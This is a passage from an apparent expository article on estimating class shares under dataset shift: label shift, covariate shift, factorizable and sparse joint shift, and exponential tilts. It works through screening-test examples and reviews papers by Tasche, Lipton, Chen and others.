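An estimate below 0 or above 1 is the simplest warning that label shift may not hold, but its strength depends on the sample size. The estimate of minus 7%, for example, follows from 5% positive results. If there were 50 positives among 1,000 people, chance is a very unlikely explanation, provided the test's source error rates are known exactly. One positive among 20 people gives the same estimate, but under label shift a result that low would occur 39% of the time if nobody were ill.

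Software may hide this warning by setting negative class weights to zero, as the retraining method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) does. This makes sense for training, but checking the assumption requires looking at the weights before that step.

Another check is to compare the adjusted counts of several classifiers, which should agree under label shift apart from sampling error. In the table above, a classifier that counts only dark lines gives an adjusted count of 33%, while one that counts any line gives 50%. With 1,000 people tested and known source rates, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points, so the 17-point gap is strong evidence against label shift. Agreement is less informative if the classifiers use the features in similar ways.

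Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn the mixture requirement into a formal test. They reduce the features to a single score, such as a predicted probability, and test whether each class keeps its distribution of scores. This is a weaker assumption than label shift for all the features, and it is enough for estimating the class shares from the score. The test has three steps:

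1. Find the mixture of the two source score distributions that comes closest to the target's, and record the remaining distance.
2. Simulate many source and target samples of the same sizes in which the assumption holds, and compute the same distance for each.
3. Take as the p-value the proportion of simulated distances that are at least as large as the real one.

Vaz and colleagues measured the test's *power*, the probability of detecting that the assumption is false, in four simulations. In each, the positive class made up 20% of the source and 60% of the target and kept its distribution of scores, while the negative class's distribution changed by varying amounts. The test used a 5% significance level and kept to it when the assumption held. They describe the power as generally high, but their power curves dip at some points where the assumption is false. In one simulation, the scores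 in the source average 0 in the negative class and 2 in the positive class. If the negative class's average rises to 2 in the target, all the scores there look like those of positives, so a mixture of 100% positives fits perfectly. The true share is still 60%, and no sample is large enough to reveal the problem.

Power also depends on the sample size. For the target with dark and pale lines, a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level would reject label shift about 63% of the time with 100 people and 90% of the time with 200, again taking the source rates as known.

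Lipton and colleagues suggest a similar check for data with many features. It weights each labelled source case by the estimated change in its class's share. It then compares the reweighted source with the target, using a general measure of distance between samples. If label shift is a good approximation, the distance should be no larger than sampling error would produce. They don't report the power of this check.

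The power they do report is for a different test, which assumes label shift and checks whether the class shares have changed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) calls such procedures "label shift testing", which is easy to misread as testing the assumption itself. Lipton and colleagues' version compares how often a classifier predicts each class in the source and the target. With a large enough sample, it would detect the rise from 24% to 45% positive results whether label shift or covariate shift had caused it. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states that an alarm from its method indicates changed class shares if the class-conditional distributions are fixed, and changed posteriors if the feature distribution is fixed.

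One can test for covariate shift by making another assumption. *Missing at Random or Not* (2020) does this for surveys with missing answers. It tests whether an answer's being missing is unrelated to the answer itself, given everything else on record. This corresponds to covariate shift, with the complete records as the source and the incomplete ones as the target. The test also assumes that one of the other variables is unrelated to whether the answer is missing, given the answer and the remaining variables. This condition resembles label shift.

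In screening, this would mean assuming that the test has the same error rates in both populations for people of the same age. Under covariate shift, the proportion of positive results at each age would then also be the same in both populations, so a difference would refute covariate shift. But the refutation would be only as reliable as the assumption about the error rates.

### Why passing a test proves little

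Suppose 30% of a district is ill and another 20% has a harmless infection that produces dark and pale lines at the same rates as the illness. The remaining 50% produce these lines at the same rates as healthy people in the source.

| Result | Ill | Healthy, with the infection | Healthy, without it | Whole target | Label shift with 50% ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark line | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
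| Pale line | 9% | 6% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| No line | 6% | 4% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| All results | 30% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are identical, so every check above would pass no matter how many people the ministry tested. The ministry would estimate 50% when the true share is 30%. Recording more symptoms would help only if some of them differed between the infection and the illness.

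If s is the true share of ill people and a fraction c of the healthy have the features of ill people, the estimate is s + c · (1 − s), which is too high. If instead a fraction d of the ill have the features of healthy people, as they might if many cases had no symptoms, the estimate is s · (1 − d), which is too low. In both cases, one class has become more like the other. Classes commonly change in this way, and tests of the mixture can't detect it.

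A target that satisfies covariate shift can also pass. If the proportions of dark, pale and absent lines stay the same, but the probability of illness given each result matches the source, label shift still fits perfectly with an estimate of 50% ill, although the true share is now 33%.

When there are many features, passing the test is some evidence against most arbitrary changes in a class, because they would make the mixture fit poorly. It is no evidence against changes that would produce an equally good fit. A failure can also mislead, since with a very large sample the test will reject label shift over departures too small to matter.

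*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that neither assumption can be verified without target labels. This is true, but the review omits that label shift can sometimes be refuted without them. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in the class-conditional distributions and in the posteriors, but these tests require labelled samples from both populations.

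### The argument from causal direction

Researchers therefore usually choose between the assumptions based on the direction of causation. They assume label shift if the class causes the features, and covariate shift if the features cause the class.

Fawcett and Flach (2005) made a distinction of this kind in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*. Webb and Ting had doubted that a classifier's true and false positive rates stay the same when class shares change, and Fawcett and Flach replied that these doubts apply mainly to one of two types of problem. González and colleagues match these types to the two ways of factorising the joint distribution. Amos Storkey also discussed the causal criterion in a chapter of *Dataset shift in machine learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, 2009).

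Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give a reason for the rule in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect is independent of how common the different causes are, so a change in the mechanism or in the frequencies of the causes gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In handwriting, for example, the intention to write a 7 causes the image, so a batch of postcodes with more 7s than usual should still contain 7s of the usual shapes.

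The argument is stronger for covariate shift than for label shift. If the features are the cause, independence gives no reason to think a change in their distribution comes with a change in the mechanism, P(Y given X). When the features are the effect, a change in their distribution might come from either the class shares or the mechanism, P(X given Y). If one already knew that the class shares had changed, independence would favour label shift. But the ministry observes only that more people test positive, and a less specific test would explain that just as well.

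Schölkopf and colleagues recognise this problem and propose ways to work out which part has changed, but these require further assumptions. Suppose a measurement equals a fixed value for each class plus bell-shaped noise. The peaks in the data then change height if only the class shares change, and width if only the noise changes. They call these proposals "rough ideas". This comparison also can't be used with a yes/no test, because its results have no peaks.

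They also looked for evidence of independence in published experiments. If the features cause the label and the mechanism is independent of them, extra unlabelled data from the same population shouldn't improve predictions. In a study of 31 regression data sets, such data reduced the error on all seven in which they judged the label to be a cause of some features (p = 0.016). On nine where the features were causes, the extra data usually helped little (p = 0.65). This fits the hypothesis, but 0.016 is the smallest p-value the test can give with seven data sets, and the sorting into causes and effects was partly subjective. Each experiment also uses a single population, so the results can't show that a mechanism stays the same from one population to another.

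### Selection, mixed features and changing mechanisms

Knowing the causal direction is not enough to tell which assumption holds if people enter the two populations in different ways. Illness causes the test result, but if a clinic selects its patients only by their results, covariate shift holds and label shift generally doesn't. Conversely, suppose smoking causes a disease and researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without it. Smoking is then as common in each group as among people in the general population with the same disease status, so label shift holds between the population and the study even though the feature causes the class.

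Selection can also break both assumptions. Suppose a clinic takes everyone in the source population who is ill or tests positive, but only a quarter of the healthy people who test negative. Then 43% of its patients are ill and 52% test positive. Assuming label shift would give an estimate of 60% ill, and assuming covariate shift would give 37%. Schölkopf and colleagues credit Storkey with describing such cases, in which selection depends on a common effect of the features and the class.

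Some features may be causes of the class while others are effects. Suppose age affects the risk of illness, and illness affects the test result. Half the source population is old, and 10% of the young and 30% of the old are ill. An outbreak then raises the share of young people who are ill to 40%. Covariate shift fails because young people with a given test result are now more likely to be ill. Label shift fails because the old people's share of the ill falls from 75% to 43%. If the test's error rates don't depend on age, dropping age from the features restores label shift. The correct overall share of ill people, 35%, then follows from the test results alone.

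The causal direction may also depend on where the labels come from. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats sentiment as a cause of the words in a text, which is plausible if the label records what the writer felt. But if the labels come from annotators who read the text, the words cause the label. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) classifies tasks by how their data were collected and puts some common language tasks in a mixed category.

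Finally, the mechanism can change along with the class shares. Lipton and colleagues imagine a classifier that usually finds pneumonia in 0.1% of patients' X-rays but finds it in 5% in January. They suspect the true share is even higher, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate it. But winter also brings other infections. If some of them look like pneumonia on an X-ray, the false positive rate also rises, and the true share could be below 5%.

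A class can change because its composition changes, even when every individual mechanism stays the same. For example, the ill people in a hospital study may be sicker than those in the district. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) studies a similar situation, in which a second factor affects the features and its relation to the class changes. The paper notes that including this factor in the label makes the problem resemble label shift. The ministry would then have to estimate the shares of severe, mild and healthy people separately, which a yes/no test can't do.

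## Why an assumption that covers both kinds of shift is too weak

The ministry's data fit both label shift and covariate shift, and causal arguments often leave the choice open. An assumption that covered both might make the choice unnecessary. He, Yang and Wang (2022) propose one in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*. Under *factorizable joint shift*, the ratio of the target's joint distribution to the source's is a function of the features times a function of the label:

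q(x, y) / p(x, y) = u(x) · v(y).

Setting v to 1 for every class gives covariate shift, with u(x) equal to the observable ratio w(x). Setting u to 1 everywhere gives label shift, with v(y) equal to the target share of class y divided by its source share.

The assumption also covers cases where neither kind of shift holds. He and colleagues imagine a hospital whose patients are both less healthy and richer than society at large. The assumption holds if being rich raises a person's chance of becoming a patient by the same factor whether or not they are healthy. It fails for the clinic that took everyone who was ill or tested positive, but only a quarter of the healthy people who tested negative, because a positive result there quadruples a healthy person's chance of admission and makes no difference to an ill person's.

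Tasche concluded in 2023 that an assumption covering both kinds of shift can't be used to estimate class shares without further constraints, despite calling the idea "very appealing at first glance". The hope was that a single method could estimate u and v from the data, and so identify whether the target differs by label shift, covariate shift or a mixture.

### Every class share fits the screening data

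With two classes, factorizable joint shift multiplies everyone's odds of illness by the same number, θ = v(ill)/v(healthy). In the source, the odds are 2:1 after a positive result and 1:18 after a negative one. In the target they are therefore 2θ:1 and θ:18, which gives

share of ill people = 0.45 · 2θ/(2θ + 1) + 0.55 · θ/(θ + 18).

The data don't restrict θ, because u can always be adjusted to make 45% of results positive. As θ grows from 0 towards infinity, the share rises continuously from 0 towards 1, so every share in between is possible.

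All that the assumption preserves in the two-by-two table is its *odds ratio*, which is

(ill, positive) · (healthy, negative) / [(ill, negative) · (healthy, positive)].

In the source this is 0.16 · 0.72 / (0.04 · 0.08), or 36. Both products contain one ill cell, one healthy cell, one positive cell and one negative cell, so the factors u and v cancel. Conversely, any table with four positive entries and an odds ratio of 36 differs from the source by a factorizable joint shift. Here are five such tables, all with 45% positive results:

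| Share of ill people | θ | Ill, positive | Ill, negative | Healthy, positive | Healthy, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.354 | 0.546 |
| 33% (covariate shift) | 1 | 0.300 | 0.029 | 0.150 | 0.521 |
| 50% (label shift) | 4 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 70% | 16.5 | 0.437 | 0.263 | 0.013 | 0.287 |
| 90% | 84 | 0.447 | 0.453 | 0.003 | 0.097 |

In the label shift row, for example, 0.40 · 0.45 / (0.10 · 0.05) is 36. The entries for 70% also give 36 before rounding, though the rounded values give about 37. The possible shares extend far beyond the interval from 33% to 50%, even though Tasche describes factorizable joint shift as interpolating between label shift and covariate shift.

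The assumption excludes some joint distributions, including both of the imagined districts. Each district's table has exactly one empty cell, and no choice of u and v can produce such a table from the source. But other tables with 9% or 89% ill satisfy the assumption, so it does not rule out either class share.

Recording more features doesn't help, and the problem remains with more classes. Choose any positive numbers v for the classes and set

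u(x) = w(x) / [sum over all classes i of v(class i) · P(class i given x)].

The result always has exactly the observed feature distribution. Only the relative sizes of the v's matter, so with k classes, k − 1 numbers remain free. For two classes, the possible shares are the same as under the support condition alone, except for the end points. In the example with strong, faint and no reactions, they still range from 25% to 60%.

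### Density ratios that change by a constant

Tasche showed in 2022 what the assumption means for the class-conditional feature distributions. Let R(x) again be the density of the features x among the ill divided by their density among the healthy. Under factorizable joint shift, this ratio changes by the same constant ρ for all features:

R(x) in the target = ρ · R(x) in the source.

With more classes, each class except the last has its own such constant, defined relative to the last class. Tasche therefore suggests the name "scaled density ratios" shift. For the screening test, ρ is 0.51 if 33% of the target are ill and 1.77 if 70% are.

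His characterisation also works in reverse. Given the target's feature distribution and a proposed set of class shares, any constants that solve a certain system of equations define a valid target with those features and shares. For two classes and a proposed share s of ill people, the system reduces to

average over the target of 1 / (1 − s + s · ρ · R(x)) = 1.

Under this equation, the density of the features among the healthy adds up to 1. When ρ is 0, the left side is 1/(1 − s), which is more than 1. As ρ increases, the left side falls continuously towards 0. So exactly one ρ satisfies the equation, whatever the value of s. Tasche's proof assumes that no features determine the class with certainty in the source.

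He also shows that ρ rises with s if the features carry any information about the class. In the screening example, it rises from about 0.27 when almost nobody is ill to about 2.53 when almost everybody is. Finding the class share is therefore equivalent to finding ρ, and neither can be determined from the unlabelled data alone.

For more than two classes, Tasche left open when the constants exist and are unique for given class shares. A theorem that Richard Sinkhorn proved in 1967 settles the case where the features take finitely many values and every combination of features and class occurs in the source. It states that one can rescale the rows and columns of a table of positive numbers to any positive totals, provided the row totals and column totals have the same sum, and that only one table results. Any set of positive class shares is therefore possible in this case.

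The assumption is more useful when the class shares are already known and the aim is to predict individual labels. If a separate survey had found that 70% of the district was ill, factorizable joint shift would imply a 97% probability of illness after a positive result and 48% after a negative one. Tasche mentions that such outside information can be available in credit risk.

### What joint importance aligning chooses

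He and colleagues propose *joint importance aligning*, which trains one neural network to represent u and another to represent v. If the target has labels, the method compares the two joint distributions, and He and colleagues prove that the best fit recovers the true product u(x) · v(y). Without target labels, it can compare only the feature distributions. They prove that the best fits are then all the pairs of functions that turn the source's feature distribution into the target's. In the screening example, every row of the table above is a best fit.

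He et al. recognise that the method can collapse to covariate shift, where v equals 1 and u accounts for the whole shift. This can happen because covariate shift is one of infinitely many perfect fits. Tasche suspects that He et al. implicitly assumed covariate shift by averaging v over the source posteriors, but this average is correct under any factorizable joint shift, and the same formula appears in Tasche's own 2026 paper.

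To prevent it, they divide the features into K groups and give u one value per group. This can make the class shares unique, but they then depend on the grouping. For example, suppose that the test with dark and pale lines shows a dark line for 25% of a target, a pale line for 20% and no line for 55%. There are three ways to divide these results into two groups:

| Results with the same value of u | Share of ill people |
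|---|---|
| Dark line and pale line | 21% |
| Dark line and no line | 48% |
| Pale line and no line | 52% |

All three reproduce the target's feature distribution exactly, so the solution the networks reach must depend on their starting values, architecture and training procedure. The method's groups don't have strict boundaries either, because a classifier gives each x a probability of belonging to each group. A flexible enough classifier could use just two groups to produce any function u that stays between two limits.

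He and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, predicting people's health from their wealth, both continuous variables. The source had 2,625 people and the target 3,000. Their method had a negative log-likelihood of 0.626 (lower is better), close to the 0.600 of a model trained on target labels. A model trained only on the source scored 0.765, and four other adaptation methods scored between 0.771 and 0.773. But the data they generated used one value of u for rich people and another for poor people, so the grouping assumption was true. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same accuracy when the assumption is false.

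### A label shift followed by a covariate shift

Tasche credits Dong and colleagues with observing that any factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The label shift multiplies the class sizes by v and keeps the distribution of features within each class the same. The covariate shift then reweights the feature distribution by u without changing the posteriors. The order can also be reversed.

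For the target with 70% ill, for instance, the first step raises the share of ill people from 20% to 81%, as an epidemic might. Because the distribution of test results within each class stays the same, 66% of people now test positive. The second step selects people by test result so that only 45% are positive, which lowers the share of ill people to 70%.

This decomposition makes the assumption more plausible, since an epidemic and a selective clinic can easily occur together. It also shows the ambiguity, because the second step can bring the proportion of positives to 45% whatever share of ill people the first step produces. If that share is 50%, the second step changes nothing and the whole change is label shift. If the first step changes nothing, the whole change is covariate shift.

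In January 2026, Tasche extended both the decomposition and his characterisation to labels of any kind, including continuous ones such as the size of an insurance claim. The two functions must satisfy a pair of equations:

target density of x / source density of x = u(x) · source average of v(Y) given X = x

target density of y / source density of y = v(y) · source average of u(X) given Y = y.

If both left sides are known, one can guess v, solve the first equation for u, use that u in the second to update v, and repeat. Tasche does not prove that this procedure converges in general. When only the features are observed, the left side of the second equation is unknown, so any positive v for which the averages are finite gives a solution.

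### Density ratios that stay exactly the same

The class shares become unique again if ρ must equal 1, so that the ratios of the class-conditional densities don't change. The label shift step must then take the class shares to their final values, and the covariate shift step may change the features but not the shares. This requires u to average 1 over the source members of every class. Tasche studied this assumption in 2017 under the name *invariant density ratios*.

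With ρ = 1, the equation for two classes becomes

average over the target of 1 / (1 − s + s · R(x)) = 1.

The left side is a convex function of s that equals 1 at s = 0. Unless R(x) is 1 for the whole target, the function is strictly convex and can equal 1 at only one other point, which is the class share. The class share lies between 0 and 1 exactly when R(x) and 1/R(x) both average more than 1 over the target, the same condition that keeps the maximum likelihood estimate between 0 and 1.

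With a yes/no test, changing the proportion of positives while keeping the posteriors would also change the share of ill people. The second step must therefore do nothing, and invariant density ratios reduce to label shift. A test with three results leaves more room. The target with 20% dark lines, 25% pale lines and 55% without a line contradicted label shift, but it satisfies the weaker assumption if 49% are ill:

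| Result | Ill, source | Healthy, source | Ratio R | Ill, target | Healthy, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark line | 50% | 5% | 10 | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| Pale line | 30% | 5% | 6 | 43.4% | 7.2% |
| No line | 20% | 90% | 2/9 | 19.8% | 89.1% |

Dark lines have become rarer in both groups and pale lines more common, but the ratios between the groups are the same.

Maximum likelihood finds this 49% because it uses the source distribution only through R. Since R is the same in the target, the proof that the likelihood peaks at the true share under label shift also works here, with the target's class-conditional distributions in place of the source's. The EM algorithm computes the same maximum from the source posteriors and class shares, which together determine R. Adjusted count gave two conflicting estimates for this target because it depends on the true and false positive rates, which can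 change even when R does not. Counting only dark lines gave 33% because the rates had fallen from 50% and 5% to 36.8% and 3.7%. Counting any line gave 50% because the rates for that count had hardly changed.

The assumption of invariant density ratios is general enough to fit any target for which the two averages exceed 1, so the dark and pale lines can no longer be used to check it. The assumption also excludes covariate shift whenever the class shares have changed, because equal posteriors then imply that ρ differs from 1, as with the 0.51 in the screening example. The constraint that makes the answer unique therefore fails to cover both kinds of shift, which was the original aim.

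When labels are continuous, even label shift may not determine the target's label distribution. Tasche gives an example with a normally distributed label and a yes/no feature, which is "yes" for about 16% of the source and 40% of the target. He ran a generalised EM algorithm from three starting distributions, and each run matched the 40% almost perfectly but produced a clearly different label distribution. A continuous label is like having infinitely many classes, and a yes/no feature can't determine the shares of even three. Tasche suggests starting from the source's label distribution. This is a reasonable convention, but it provides no evidence about the target.

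### The general conditional shift model

Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, arrive at the same constraint by another route. Their model requires that

Q(x given class i) / P(x given class i) = h(x) for every class i,

with the same function h for all classes. Dividing this equation for one class by the equation for another cancels h, which leaves the density ratios unchanged.

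The class shares and h are both provably identifiable if the source's class-conditional densities are linearly independent and every class occurs in the target. The proof also requires every candidate for h to turn each of these densities into another valid density, so that it still integrates to 1. This requirement rules out the free constants of factorizable joint shift. Linear independence, which is also the condition under label shift, extends uniqueness from two classes to any number.

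Lang and Liu motivate the model with COVID-19, after which the symptoms of patients with a given disease may have changed. But the common factor h is very restrictive here. If loss of smell became twice as common among people with one disease, it would also have to become twice as common among people with every other disease and among the healthy. The assumption is more natural when one of the features is uninformative, such as the time of day of a test. If, in both populations, the time gives no further information about illness once the result is known, testing hours can change freely while each class keeps its distribution of results.

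To estimate the class shares, Lang and Liu train a neural network to predict the source posteriors, convert these into density ratios, and maximise the likelihood of the target features. This does not require estimating h. The EM algorithm maximises the same likelihood under label shift, so both methods give the same estimate when they use the same posteriors. Lang and Liu's shift model makes that estimate correct under a wider range of conditions than label shift.

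Lang and Liu's bound on the error has one term of order 1/√n_Q, where n_Q is the number of target examples, and another for the error in the source posteriors. Under label shift, an estimate that uses a fixed classifier's confusion matrix can avoid the second term, because the matrix's entries are simple proportions. Under general conditional shift, the confusion matrix may change, so the estimate depends on how well the network has learned the posteriors. Lang and Liu show that learning the posteriors can still be feasible with many features if they have a simple structure, for example if they depend on a sum of separate effects.

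## Weaker assumptions that still determine the class shares

Label shift can fail for a whole population and still hold within parts of it. Suppose a test detects an illness more reliably in old people than in young people. If the target population is older than the source, the test's overall true positive rate will be higher in the target, even if the rate within each age group is unchanged.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) proposed *sparse joint shift* for such cases in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. This assumption requires label shift to hold only within groups defined by some of the features. In their example, a company's customers became more likely to cancel in some states and less likely in others, but the customers who cancel in each state have the same characteristics as before.

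Let T(x) be the group to which a person with features x belongs. The assumption is that

Q(X given class i and group t) = P(X given class i and group t) for every class i and group t.

The group sizes and the class shares within each group can both change. If a single group contains everyone, this is label shift. If every combination of features forms its own group, the equation is always true, so it adds no assumption.

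### Correcting within groups

In Tasche's version of the method, one trains a classifier on the whole source, splits both samples into groups, and applies the confusion-matrix correction separately in each:

sum over classes i of Q(class i given group t) · P(prediction j given class i and group t) = Q(prediction j given group t).

The overall share of each class is the average of its shares in the groups, weighted by the groups' sizes in the target.

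Take a test with the following error rates in two age groups:

| | Young | Old | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Ill, source | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate, source | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate, source | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Share of the target | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Positive results, target | 16% | 55% | 39.4% |

Among the young, the estimated share of ill people is (0.16 − 0.05)/0.55, or 20%. Among the old, it is (0.55 − 0.20)/0.70, or 50%. The overall estimate is therefore 0.40 · 0.20 + 0.60 · 0.50, or 38%. A single correction for everyone would give (0.394 − 0.125)/0.625, or 43%. This is too high because it uses the source's overall true positive rate of 0.75. The rate in the target is 0.84, since old people make up 79% of the ill there, compared with 50% in the source.

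The ministry could tell from the ages alone that label shift does not hold for age and test result together. Half of the ill and half of the healthy are old in the source, so under label shift half of any target would be old too. Tasche suggests a more general check, which is to compare the grouped and ungrouped estimates. If label shift holds for the whole population, it also holds within any group, so the two estimates should agree apart from sampling error.

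Data can refute sparse joint shift in the same ways as label shift, one group at a time. With a yes/no test, the only requirement is that the proportion of positives be between 5% and 60% among the young and between 20% and 90% among the old. If some healthy old people caught an infection that made them test positive, the data would still fit the assumption.

Smaller groups make the assumption more plausible but leave less data for each correction. If a hospital study has 100 ill people and the ministry forms 20 groups, it has to estimate each group's true positive rate from about five ill people.

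### When the class shares are unique

Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, gives a condition for uniqueness. With k classes, choose k nonnegative functions of the features, f₁ to fₖ, and compute a k-by-k matrix for each group t:

Rᵢⱼ(t) = source average of fᵢ(X) among members of class j in group t.

If R(t) has rank k in every group, only one joint distribution satisfies sparse joint shift for these groups and matches the observed target features. When each fᵢ is 1 for people whom a classifier assigns to class i and 0 for everyone else, R(t) is the group's confusion matrix, and having rank k means that this matrix is invertible.

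For two classes, suitable functions exist exactly when the source posterior varies within every group. A lemma by Tasche requires only that the posterior vary within at least some of the groups, which isn't enough. If the test were positive equally often for ill and healthy old people, its results could not determine how many old people are ill, however well it worked for the young.

Grouping people by a sufficient transformation of the features is therefore the worst choice here, even though sufficiency is what preserves covariate shift. If everyone in a group has the same source posterior, the remaining features don't help identify who in the group is ill.

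The theorem also covers the case where the right groups are unknown. Suppose one candidate for the target distribution satisfies the assumption for age groups, another satisfies it for men and women, and both match the observed feature distribution. If label shift holds within a group, it also holds within any subgroup defined by the features, so both candidates satisfy the assumption for groups defined by age and sex together. If R has full rank in all of these combined groups, the two candidates must be the same distribution.

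Chen and colleagues prove a similar theorem using linear independence. They allow any grouping by at most m of the d features. Two such groupings can together involve 2m features, and at least one informative feature must be left over, so m must be less than half of d. This is why they call the shift "sparse".

### Searching for the groups

To estimate the shift, Chen and colleagues weight the labelled source cases so that the source's features match the target's. Each weight may depend on the class and on at most m features. The version of their method for discrete features, SEES-d, tries every set of m features in turn, and the version for continuous features, SEES-c, penalises weights that depend on many features.

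One test of SEES-d used Israeli COVID-19 records with an artificial shift. In the source data, 40% of both young and old people tested positive. In the target data, 50% of the young and 80% of the old did. SEES-d correctly identified age as the grouping feature. It estimated that a classifier's accuracy would change by 16.7 percentage points, close to the true change of 15.5. A method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

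Age had the same distribution in source and target, but most other features did not. Looking for features whose distributions had changed would therefore have led to the wrong groups.

They also used three data sets with real shifts, training a classifier on one state or year and estimating its accuracy in another. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points:

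| Data | SEES-c | SEES-d | Assuming label shift | Assuming covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Chen and colleagues report that their method reduces the error by up to 66%, a figure that compares SEES-c with the covariate shift method on the insurance data. On those data, the label shift method did slightly better than SEES-d. The same weights would also give estimates of the class shares, but Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate those would be. The results suggest that real shifts between states are often closer to sparse joint shift than to covariate shift or label shift.

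Chen and colleagues prove that SEES-d finds the right features in a large enough sample if the assumption holds exactly for some set of m features and the classifier's predictions are informative enough. In practice, nobody knows whether any such set exists. Tasche objects that a better fit to the target's features doesn't make a grouping more likely to be right, since covariate shift always fits perfectly. Splitting groups further never worsens the fit. SEES-d also compares groupings by their fit to different sets of features, which Tasche likens to "comparing apples to pears".

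Two groupings can even fit equally well and give very different answers. Suppose the source is still the one in the table above, but 60% of the target is young, and 16% of the young and 48% of the old test positive. The ministry could group people by age and use the test results to estimate the share of ill people in each group, or group them by test result and use their ages. In the source, 40% of the ill people who test positive are young, compared with 20% of the healthy people who test positive. In the target, one third of the people who test positive are young, so two thirds of the people who test positive would have to be ill.

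| Groups | Ill in each group | Ill overall |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Young 20%, old 40% | 28% |
| Test result | Positive 67%, negative 64% | 65% |

Both groupings reproduce the target's features exactly, and each satisfies the rank condition. The theorem for unknown groups doesn't apply because the two groupings together use up both features. A doctor would choose age because the test plausibly works the same way in people of the same age, but this is medical knowledge that can't be learned from the data. In 2023 Tasche wrote that finding suitable groups is an open problem when theory doesn't suggest any.

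### When sparse joint shift and covariate shift agree

In the first example, 16% of the young test positive in both populations, so the within-group correction returns the source share of 20%. Covariate shift, applied to age and test result together, also gives 20%. The two assumptions disagree about the old, among whom positive results have risen from 34% to 55%. Covariate shift implies that 30% of the old are ill, while sparse joint shift implies 50%. The overall estimates are 26% under covariate shift and 38% under sparse joint shift.

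Tasche proves that this agreement is general. If the features have the same distribution within each group in both populations, and R has full rank in every group, then either both assumptions hold or neither does. When they hold, the class shares within groups haven't changed, so

Q(class i) = sum over groups t of Q(group t) · P(class i given group t).

Researchers can check from unlabelled data whether the feature distributions within groups are unchanged, but even if they are, the two assumptions may not hold. Tasche's counterexample keeps these distributions fixed and replaces every source posterior with its square. For the young, the probability of illness would fall from 75% to 56% after a positive result and from 9.5% to 0.9% after a negative one. Only about 10% of them would be ill, even though their test results would be the same.

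In general, neither assumption implies the other. Chen and colleagues say that sparse joint shift includes "sparse covariate shift", by which they mean covariate shift where the feature distributions within groups stay the same.

### Exponential tilts

Another approach is to let every class change its feature distribution, but only according to a simple formula. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, assume that

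log[q(x, class i) / p(x, class i)] = αᵢ + θᵢ · T(x),

where T(x) is now a list of numbers computed from the features, and each class has its own constant αᵢ and its own list of slopes θᵢ. If every slope is zero, this is label shift. If all classes have the same constant and slopes, it is covariate shift of a particular form.

Tasche notes that an exponential tilt implies sparse joint shift for the groups of people who share the same T(x). But researchers often use hundreds of neural network outputs as T(x), so hardly any two people have the same values. Sparse joint shift then adds almost no restriction, and the class shares depend on the exponential formula for the tilt.

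Maity and colleagues fit the model by choosing the constants and slopes so that the reweighted source has the target's features. They maximise

target average of log[sum over classes i of P(class i given X) · exp(αᵢ + θᵢ · T(X))] − log[source average of exp(α_Y + θ_Y · T(X))],

where Y is the source case's own class. Like the EM algorithm, this needs only a classifier's posteriors. With all slopes set to zero, the method reduces to maximum likelihood under label shift. The estimated share of a class is its source share multiplied by the average of its weights exp(αᵢ + θᵢ · T(X)), after scaling the weights to average 1 over the whole source.

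A good match doesn't guarantee the right class shares, because different tilts can produce the same feature distribution. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve in each class, centred on 0 for healthy people and on 2 for ill people. Tilting a bell curve with T(x) = x moves its centre without changing its width. If 70% of the target lies around 0 and 30% around 3, the healthy may have stayed at 0 while the ill moved from 2 to 3, in which case 30% are ill. But the ill could instead have moved to 0 and the healthy to 3, in which case 70% are ill. Maity and colleagues compare this to label switching in clustering, where an algorithm finds the clusters but can't tell which class each one represents.

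The tilt is provably unique if every class has an anchor set, a set of feature values that only members of that class have in the source, and T(x) varies enough within each anchor set. Suppose only ill people have readings above 8 and only healthy people have readings below 3. Above 8, the observable ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) must equal exp(α + θ · x), where α and θ are the values for the ill, so two different readings are enough to find them. Two different readings below 3 likewise give α and θ for the healthy. The formula then extends both tilts to the readings in between, where the classes overlap.

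The two tilts together must also reproduce w(x) in the overlap, which provides a check on the formula. A mismatch shows that the formula is wrong, but other combinations of changes could have produced the same features even if the tilts match w(x). The bell curves have no anchor sets because each extends over the whole line.

In experiments with bird photographs, Maity and colleagues used the weights to choose among 120 classifiers. When the target contained only birds on atypical backgrounds, which made up 5% of the source, the classifier chosen this way was right 74% of the time, compared with 62% for one chosen by its accuracy in the source. When the target contained only birds on land, the weights led to a worse choice, with 82% accuracy instead of 85%. They didn't measure errors in the class shares in these experiments.

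### Tilts that the target's features cannot distinguish

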